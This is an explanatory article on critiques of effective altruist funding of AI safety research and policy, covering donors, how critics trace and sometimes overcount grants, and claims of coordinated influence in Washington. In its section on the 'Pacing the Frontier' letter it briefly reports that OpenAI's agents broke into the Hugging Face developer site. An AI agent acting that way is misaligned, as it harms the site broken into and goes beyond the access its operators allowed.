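# Critiques of effective altruist funding and influence on AI safety and policy

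## The donors, the field they funded and their critics

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It starts from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who thinks it right to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. According to an explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the movement's first organisations were GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income.

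Effective altruists first favoured causes that were inexpensive and had countable results. *Inside effective altruism*, published by MIT Technology Review in 2022, reported GiveWell's estimate that the more than $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives. That works out at roughly $5,200 a life, and there is no comparable figure for work on artificial intelligence.

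AI became a concern of effective altruists through longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The argument rests on expected value. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving to the end of the Earth's lifespan and, if it does, a further 1 percent chance of settling other planets and lasting 100 trillion years. The joint probability is 1 in 10,000, so this possibility alone adds 10 billion expected years of civilisation. If those years are on average about as good as the present, even a slight reduction in the risk of civilisation ending early can outweigh very large benefits to people now alive. Nearly every step is open to dispute, starting with the probabilities, which nobody has measured.

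An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists rank AI high among these risks, partly because they were influenced by the rationalists, a related online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity.

Two research fields with easily confused names deal with harm from AI. AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent harm from AI, and the part these donors fund mostly concerns catastrophe. AI ethics is research and advocacy on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. The fields share some methods, such as testing systems for bad behaviour, but they developed around different people and funders.

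Effective altruism has no leader and no agreed boundary. Cari Tuna, one of its biggest donors, prefers to stress the ideas over the label. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, though many of the people around him are. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that it is false to equate the movement with AI safety, and that global health has for years received much more money than AI (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Critics who call a person or group "EA-linked" may therefore be referring to a shared conviction, a past job or a single grant.

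### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017. For most of its history, its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). They investigated causes and recommended grants, and the foundation supplied nearly all the money.

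The staff choose causes by three tests: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other philanthropists spend on it, and how much additional money could help. They then look for the best grants within each cause. For lead poisoning, they can measure lead levels in a population. In other fields, such as the risk of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving (2025) concedes that formal calculation helps less, and the staff use intermediate goals and qualitative comparison instead. Grants to prevent AI catastrophe are similarly difficult to assess, so they depend heavily on grantmakers' judgement.

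Tuna has explained the interest in AI by analogy with nuclear power. In her account, early accidents led the United States to regulate the industry almost out of existence, and more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented both the accidents and the overreaction. She told Forbes India's *Change agents* that competition pushes AI companies to move as fast as possible, while managing the risks requires coordination across companies and countries. She presents regulation as friendly to the technology, though some critics regard the couple as enemies of it.

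The organisation changed how it works as well as its name. Its programmes have become funds that outside donors can contribute to, and it advises people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Each fund now lists its own featured grants, whereas Open Philanthropy kept one central database.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which chooses grants in a quite different way. Its method is called the S-process, after the simulation software it uses. In each round the funders agree on six "recommenders", who read the applications. The recommenders and funders each enter numbers that estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and an algorithm turns those numbers into proposed grants.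 The design favours enthusiasm over consensus, so a project can get money if one recommender rates it highly, even if the others are indifferent.

Tallinn had tied his giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 this committed him to giving 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $51 million. He also complained that money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund had become "ridiculously contested" and said he wanted applicants to raise funds more widely. The fund's next round recommended about $34 million in grants from Tallinn, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About $15 million of that was for applications aimed at fairness, freedom or both, so even Tallinn's money does not all go to preventing extinction.

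The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, both receives donations and makes grants. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and several others founded it in 2014, and Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million in its early years. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, donated a holding of a novelty cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. The institute had depended on other people's grants, but could now make its own and campaign independently. Buterin has also been a large donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation that did some of the earliest work on AI catastrophe.

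The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set it up in 2022, with MacAskill among its advisers. In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate, MacAskill had suggested to him that he might do the most good by "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative career and donating the proceeds. By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments. Its listed interests included AI, "space governance" and "empowering exceptional people", and it committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had helped to found.

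In November 2022 FTX declared bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honour many of its commitments, and in 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Because of the collapse, the movement lost its best-known donor and much of its good reputation, and AI safety groups came to depend more on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

That dependence may not last. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer estimates in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that those pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given in total. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, or when. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

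### How the money reached the field

Much of the money paid for research. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington; the AI institute Mila in Montreal; and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions. The FTX Future Fund backed a legal research group that had grown out of an effective altruist club at Harvard Law School, and individual academics including an economist at Brown and an alignment researcher at Cornell.

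Donors also paid to bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving has a fund for general capacity that helps people find full-time work on global catastrophic risks and pays academics to develop courses. The career-coaching charity 80,000 Hours steers graduates toward the same work, and fellowships give newcomers a first salary, some of them in policy jobs. A field that does this for ten years ends up with many staff who share an education, a set of friends and a funder. Supporters call this field-building, while suspicious observers see it as recruitment. The grant records alone are not enough to decide which description is fairer.

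The rest of the money went to persuasion and to intermediaries. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute as backers of Encode AI, an advocacy group that helped organise a July 2026 open letter calling for a slowdown in automated AI development. Bankman-Fried also put money into elections. A political action committee he established spent $11 million backing Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who lost a 2022 congressional primary in Oregon. Some grants pass through several organisations. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy together gave more than $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises other rich donors. Longview then opened its own Longtermism Fund.

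### The critics

Academic ethicists object to the priorities. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after a career in AI research, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. She also objected to the method, arguing that trying to compute the single best thing to do from whatever data are at hand repeats a mistake that machine-learning researchers warn each other about. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, collaborated with Gebru and others on the 2021 paper that called large language models "stochastic parrots". Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led the White House science office in 2022 while it drew up a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, privacy and unsafe systems already in use.

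Another group works closer to the engineering and doubts the forecasts. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), about products that do not do what their sellers claim, and have since argued for treating AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades. Deborah Raji studies how outsiders can audit AI systems that companies have already deployed. In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

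Critics inside the movement tend to accept that catastrophic risks matter but object to how few people decide what to do about them. *Democratizing Risk*, a paper that Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre Tallinn co-founded, circulated with Carla Zoe Cremer in 2021, discusses the field's attachment to one "techno-utopian" way of thinking. Kemp told MIT Technology Review that a small number of funders with a particular ideology select, knowingly or not, the ideas that suit them, and that researchers who want money learn to use the same language. Some critics of large philanthropy say much the same about rich donors in general. Farhad Ebrahimi, whose Chorus Foundation is giving away its entire endowment, wants communities to set their own priorities. MacAskill answered this kind of criticism in 2018 by saying he would need an argument that opposing inequality in some particular way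 was actually the best thing to do.

People who trace this funding link groups to donors through grant databases, tax and election filings, and biographies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, was doing this years before writers on the American right took it up. They began in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. DataRepublican set out to chart the whole network in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*.

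The Trump administration's criticism of effective altruism grew out of its dispute with people who want AI development slowed. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who became the administration's AI adviser in 2025, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups that push for tougher rules. In mid-September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". A memo by an outside adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) also quotes a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who calls the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

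| Critics | What they object to | What they tend to want for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Academic ethicists | Money and attention go to speculative harms | Binding rules on companies now |
| Technically informed critics | Forecasts of catastrophe outrun the evidence | Divided: Raji favours outside audits, Ng opposes rules on the models themselves |
| Critics inside the movement | A few funders decide which ideas survive | Caution, with more people deciding |
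| Funding tracers | Groups that look independent share donors | Often fewer new rules, though views vary |
| Trump administration and allies | The movement inflates danger to win regulation | Faster development, few rules |

These critics disagree too much to make a good coalition. Gebru and Sacks both accuse effective altruists of dwelling on science fiction, but she wants the government to restrain AI companies and he fears that it will. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that found the movement about 70 percent left-leaning, 75 percent white and 69 percent male. Conservatives point to the political leaning in such surveys, while critics on the left point to the race and sex of the movement's members.

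A critic's motive is weak evidence of whether a charge is true. Forlini thinks the administration's attacks are a way to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation, and Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, a reprinted editorial from The Economist, complains that critics find it easier to attack the nerds than their argument. Both observations seem right. But a grant in a tax filing is real whether DataRepublican or a friendly journalist finds it, and Kemp's worry about funders is not false just because Sacks can use it.

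## How critics trace the money, and what the sums mean

People who trace this funding usually start with the funders' own websites. Weiss-Blatt did so in December 2023 for *2023*, a Techdirt article on how fear of human extinction had come to dominate talk about AI. She combined effective altruist organisations' grant pages with two sites that collect such records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. A typical entry gives the recipient, amount, date and a line on the purpose, which is often enough to connect a donor with a campaign group in an afternoon.

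The databases are voluntary, so funders decide what to post and when. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco compiled the records of four grantmakers and at first concluded that effective altruist giving had been falling since 2022. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Jacco withdrew the conclusion after adding better figures and more funders, because late reporting had caused part of the apparent decline.

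US tax filings fill some of the gaps. Most American charities file a public yearly return, Form 990, which covers their income, spending, senior staff pay and grants to other organisations. Private foundations such as Good Ventures file a variant that also names their large donors, but ordinary charities can remove donors' names from the public copy. A charity with a filing extension can take until November to report on the previous calendar year, so a grant made in January may not become public for almost two years.

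Donor-advised funds make money harder to trace. A donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which groups should get the money. The sponsor's tax return lists those groups but does not match them to donors. Jacobin's *Charity Ends at Home* (2026) objects that such funds and family foundations both let rich people take the tax break without giving up control of the money. Foundation money is easier to trace, however, because a foundation has to publish its grants.

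Election filings name people who give more than $200 to a federal candidate or political committee, along with their employers. A super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums for election advertising, must also name its donors. But a donor may be a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which need not say who funds it. Public First, one such non-profit, planned to back candidates from both parties through two super PACs. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that Public First aimed to raise at least $50 million and that Anthropic gave it $20 million. That donation is publicly known because Anthropic announced it. The opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in a year, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Bloomberg (2026) reported a complaint about the transparency of political spending by AI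 super PACs, which say they have complied with the law.

Lobbying filings show who pays registered lobbyists and on which issues, but they leave out many other efforts to influence lawmakers. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found a filing in which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, registered its first federal lobbyist. She also found that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had already met two dozen lawmakers while it was still planning to start formal lobbying. Its first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance, so neither a grant database nor a lobbying record would have identified them.

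Where financial records are lacking, people tracing the money turn to biographies, job advertisements and lists of conference speakers. Matsakis found Americans for Responsible Innovation through a job listing. Its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, told her that he was paying for everything himself, so the link to effective altruism was personal. He had helped start a student group for the movement at Harvard. Matsakis linked the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute to the movement through a 2016 speaker biography of its founder, Daniel Colson, which said he had co-directed a project to set up effective altruism student groups at every college. By 2023 Colson was distancing himself from the movement. Unlike a grant record, an old biography is evidence only of a past affiliation, not of funding.

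### Counting a dollar twice

Many grantmakers give to other grantmakers, so adding up their totals counts some money more than once. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a gift of $1 billion to GiveWell, which passes money on to global health charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*). Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Jacco puts GiveWell's income from other donors at around $300 million a year.

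If GiveWell passes on everything it receives in 2026, it will record $1.3 billion in grants and Coefficient Giving will record $2 billion. These add up to $3.3 billion, but only $2.3 billion will have gone out, because both totals include Coefficient Giving's $1 billion gift to GiveWell. Of that $2.3 billion, $1.3 billion is for global health, which leaves at most $1 billion for everything else Coefficient Giving supports, including farm animals, housing and AI. A critic who presented the $3.3 billion as money for AI campaigns would overstate the true sum more than threefold.

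Careful compilers remove duplicate grants, but they use different methods, so honest compilers can get different totals from the same records. Jacco deleted grants from Open Philanthropy's list if they were also in GiveWell's database. An earlier compiler seems to have deleted every GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy helped fund, which removes too much when a grant had several donors.

It is also unclear which funders belong on the list. As one of Jacco's readers objected, being an "EA funder" is a matter of degree, and grantmakers who would never use the label support many of the same charities. The reader thought it better to start from the charities and work back to all their donors. Jacco had looked into this and found the data much harder to get than expected.

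### What the totals cover

The smallest of the well-known figures is also the easiest to interpret, because it covers one funder and one subject. In October 2023 Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million to prevent harms from future AI models. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic book chapter by Campos and Schiff, gives almost the same figure for the period up to 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* page puts the sum at about $336 million since 2017, or 12 percent of Open Philanthropy's reported giving over those years.

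In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars from effective altruist funders since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, but she also included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out money for work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. If Open Philanthropy gave $330 million, the others gave about $170 million, which is plausible, although the FTX portion may include grants that the fund promised but never paid.

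Some of her smaller numbers are less reliable. She wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, but the $10 million he gave in 2015 was much less than Buterin's cryptocurrency gift. Her percentage can be right only for records that exclude Buterin's gift.

She also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer of effective altruism, who calculated that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 people from malaria. His calculation assumes that saving a life costs $5,000, which is close to what GiveWell's figures imply. The 100,000 lives are a reasonable measure of what the donors gave up if they would otherwise have bought malaria nets.

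By November 2025 the figure critics cited had doubled. Sacks, drawing on Weiss-Blatt's updated map of the funding, blamed public distrust of AI on what Roytburg (2025) describes as an alleged $1 billion plot. The sum is plausible as a cumulative total for more than ten years, but adding up grants cannot show whether the money paid for a plot.

Readers can check critics' sums against Coefficient Giving's own records. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. Technical AI safety research received $157 million of this, up from $46 million in 2024, and the 2025 money was spread over more than 200 grants. The $157 million excludes AI policy and most training programmes, so the total for AI must be higher.

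The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that full amount at $400 million. Its compiler added up 226 public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. The estimate could be too high, because the second fund also pays for work outside AI. It could also be too low, because some grants are not public, and 226 looks like too few for the whole programme if technical research alone received more than 200.

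The bulletin does the same for other funders. Longview Philanthropy comes next with $60 million, then the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. The rows for 2025 total about $554 million, including some double counting that the compiler considers minor. The individual figures are rough. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a survey of the movement's fundraising, puts Longview at around $30 million for the same year, half the bulletin's estimate. Even so, the field appears to have received about as much in 2025 as Weiss-Blatt found for the previous ten years combined. Her half billion and the bulletin's 2025 total add up to more than $1 billion, even without counting 2024.

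The bulletin's forecasts deserve more suspicion. It forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. But according to The Next Web, roughly half of this year's $2 billion is going to GiveWell's recommended charities. Unless the total rises well above $2 billion, spending $1 billion on AI safety would leave nothing for animals, housing or pandemics. In March, Coefficient Giving also warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

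A Pirate Wires essay (2026) attacking effective altruism as a philosophy states that six aligned grantmakers gave $1.25 billion in 2025. This almost certainly includes causes other than AI, since it is more than twice the bulletin's total for the AI field. Coefficient Giving gave about $1 billion across all its causes, so the five smaller grantmakers would only have to give $250 million between them. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem*, Moore and Hoeijmakers estimate that the movement's fundraisers and grantmakers moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 for all causes, including mosquito nets.

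The largest figure, $43 billion, comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, which the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, published in late April 2026 (Bull Moose Project, *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, 2026). The report adds $5.9 billion in past spending to $37.8 billion in pledges. The pledges make up 86 percent of the total and match Transformer's estimate for Anthropic's co-founders. Nobody has spent this money, and pledges can go unfulfilled for a long time. Members of Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs commit to charity, have promised over $10 billion and so far donated about $950 million.

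Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion already spent. That is close to everything the organisation had given until recently, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy put at more than $4 billion across global health, animals, AI and the effective altruism community. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, says the money went "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but it also funded trials of a malaria vaccine.

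The report attributes $611 million in political donations to a group of donors that includes Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the investor Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million. The report's summary claims that 99.8 percent of the $611 million went to Democrats. Buzzetti's press release applies the same percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post, in a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, includes gifts to AI safety organisations in the $611 million. At most one of these three accounts can match the report's calculation.

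Pixel Envy also looked at who made the accusation. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post's article relied on the head of Build American AI without saying that the group belongs to Leading the Future. These connections don't make the sums wrong, but readers deserve to know about them, just as Transformer's readers deserve to know about Coefficient Giving.

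| Sum | Where it appears | What it covers | Period | Paid or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $330 million | Matsakis | AI, from Open Philanthropy only | To October 2023 | Paid |
| $500 million | Techdirt | Catastrophic AI risk, several funders | 2014 to 2023 | Mostly paid |
| $1 billion | Sacks, in Roytburg | Groups warning about AI | Apparently cumulative, to 2025 | Apparently paid |
| About $554 million | Sum of rows in *AI safety funder bulletin* | AI safety, eight funders | 2025 | Paid, partly estimated |
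| $1.25 billion | Pirate Wires | Almost certainly all causes, six funders | 2025 | Paid |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | All causes | Many years | Paid |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project | Undecided | Future | Promised |

On these figures, AI safety grants through 2025 total somewhat more than $1 billion. This is roughly 3 percent of the Bull Moose Project's headline figure, but still a lot of money for a small field.

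### The network behind "Pacing the Frontier"

Critics who trace the money also map personal connections. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, investigated "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The Review argues that effective altruists planned a campaign around the letter after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face. It says that the letter's sponsors, the outside investigators of the break-in and a researcher who resigned in September all have ties to the movement, and that events followed one another too neatly to be spontaneous.

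The best-supported link is Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders. According to the Review, he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. If this is correct, he can fairly be said to have a background in effective altruism. The Review also reports that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview.

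The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is much weaker. The Review writes that he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and that its founder, Jason Crawford, is an effective altruist. Both statements are unverified, and the Review gives no evidence for the second. Crawford is best known for promoting technological progress, which makes him an unlikely supporter of a slowdown.

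The Review also mentions that Adler donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First, whose main funder is Anthropic. Anthropic states that its gifts to Public First Action are for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate. Even with that restriction, the gifts may free other money for elections. But Adler gave money to the PAC, which is evidence of his politics and doesn't suggest that any of its other funders paid him.

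The Review's argument about Encode AI relies on two funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and it says Tallinn founded and currently leads both. Tallinn funds the first, but he was only one of the institute's five co-founders, according to Techdirt. The Review gives no evidence that he leads the institute now, and Tegmark has long been its public face. If this is a mistake, it matters to the argument because it presents two separate funders as under one man's control.

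METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that investigated the break-in, have ties to the movement. Campos and Schiff confirm that the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, incubated an auditing organisation, which the Review identifies as METR. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, worked at Coefficient Giving until 2025. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That is stronger evidence of Redwood's ties than anything in the Review, which focuses on the past relationship between Redwood's founder and Bankman-Fried's colleague Caroline Ellison.

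But Smith also reports that OpenAI, which had good reason to want a mild report, brought in both organisations to analyse the attack. Effective altruists could have staged the affair only if OpenAI had chosen the investigators they wanted.

The Review says that representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who each introduced AI bills on 23 July, had accepted donations from Anthropic, and it ranks the company first among Obernolte's contributors. But federal law forbids companies to give their own money to candidates, so such rankings mostly add up employees' personal donations. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that donations from AI company staff are now large enough to help decide races. Anthropic's rank among Obernolte's contributors also complicates the Bull Moose Project's story, since he is a Republican.

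The most suggestive evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo were among three people who reposted the thread within 15 minutes. They very probably knew it was coming. But arranging an interview in advance is normal for anyone who wants to be heard, and the timing doesn't connect Coxon to the July letter or to a donor.

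The map has no comparison group. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money in the bulletin's table for 2025, so there is a better than one in three chance that three dollars drawn at random from the table all came from it. Anyone who picks three AI safety organisations should therefore expect to find the same donor behind them, whether or not they have ever worked together. To support its accusation, the Review would need to show that links are more common among the people it accuses than among others in the field.

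The method can also implicate almost anyone. By The Stanford Review's own standard, one of its founders helped start the movement it is exposing. Peter Thiel co-founded the Review as a student in 1987, and Campos and Schiff record that he later became the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### What a shared funder shows

A shared funder does show dependence. Asked whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist". Such an organisation has few other sources of funding if it loses its main donor, and its staff can work out without being told which criticisms might put that funding at risk. The problem may grow. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026) predicts that much of the money from newly rich AI employees will pass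 through Coefficient Giving and Longview.

Self-censorship is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but grant records cannot confirm it because they do not record papers that people decided not to write. To find out, a researcher would have to interview grantees in confidence, or compare what organisations publish before and after a large grant.

A grant does not show what the recipient believes. An Open Philanthropy newsletter promoting Narayanan's published conversation with Cotra about the pace of AI development describes him as a grantee. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, is one of the best-known sceptics, so a network map that marked every grantee as an advocate of AI doom would mislabel him. The source of the money also cannot make a finding false. A critic who thinks METR and Redwood's 91-page report on the break-in is wrong can point to the specific errors.

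Campos and Schiff's chapter is the main academic study of these donors. It is a narrative review that draws a history and an argument from research papers, news articles and the field's own blog posts. Campos and Schiff did no interviews and built no dataset of grants, and they call for other researchers to do such work. The chapter therefore helps explain how dependence and conflicts of interest could arise, but it does not show how often they change what a grantee does.

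Campos and Schiff trace the field's beginning to 2000 and the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relied on a small group of private donors. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme in 2016 and quickly became the field's main grantmaker. Campos and Schiff write that its large, steady funding let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels, from fellowships and conferences to new organisations. They also argue that relying on a few rich donors leaves a movement vulnerable when those donors run into trouble, as Bankman-Fried's fall showed, and that a broader base of support might have made the movement more resilient.

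They also take conflicts of interest seriously, because the people trying to prevent harm from AI and the people building it often belong to the same social circles. They compare this to environmentalists having oil executives as close friends. These friendships may make funders reluctant to support anything the companies would find too hostile. If they are right, the usual suspicion needs adjusting, since the donors' influence might make AI safety groups too gentle with AI companies.

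The chapter gives less support to people who see a single coordinated network. Campos and Schiff describe a field that shares a culture but disagrees about strategy. Some members think safety-minded companies such as Anthropic are the best hope, while others think those companies have done more than anyone to speed up a dangerous race. Some want to use language models to automate safety research, while others want a halt to advanced AI development. Donors have no obvious way to settle these arguments. A conservation charity can count animals or test the water, but nobody can observe how many extinctions a grant has prevented. Grantmakers therefore have to judge success by indirect signs, which already depend on their theory of the danger.

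Even a publicly known grant is hard to evaluate, because its effect depends on what would have happened without it. Critics and defenders agree that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, but they disagree about what the grant did. Critics inside the field say the money helped the company succeed and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that without it OpenAI would have turned to other funders or raised money a little earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's approach to safety.

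## The charge that donors steered government policy

Critics say that donors tied to effective altruism paid to put sympathetic people close to the officials deciding AI policy, and that this changed American and British policy. It is hard to know what those governments would have done without the donors' money.

Influence on government can mean access, agenda-setting or drafting. Access means meeting officials or working in their offices. Agenda-setting means affecting which problems officials take up. Drafting means supplying text that ends up in a bill, an order or a regulation. An adviser can have access for years without changing anything, and a memo from an outsider can become law. Access is much easier to document than agenda-setting or drafting, because offices can name their staff but rarely publish early drafts or list the subjects they decided to ignore.

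The charge has four premises:

1. Donors' money placed people in policy posts.
2. Those people shared the donors' priorities.
3. Policy came out differently because of them.
4. The arrangement was undisclosed or improper.

If nobody hid anything or broke a reasonable rule, the critics have described successful advocacy, which is legal and common.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Brendan Bordelon, a reporter at Politico, made the charge widely known in a series of articles in late 2023. In October he published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a non-profit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find temporary posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3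 million for its first group of fellows.

Horizon fellows were well placed to influence AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him prepare AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

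Some of these fellows had less to do with AI law than the list suggests. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and, according to his office, had limited involvement in AI. The Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research. But the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices attended a closed Senate forum on AI with senators and the heads of technology companies. Deborah Raji, one of the network's critics, also attended. Senator Cory Booker went to a briefing that civil liberties groups held on Capitol Hill that month. The critics therefore had some access to senators, though less than a fellow gets from a year on a senator's staff.

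Horizon responds that Congress needs the help. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, adds in its evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that fewer than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates go into government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Cruz later became one of the fiercest critics of the advisers who came to supply that expertise.

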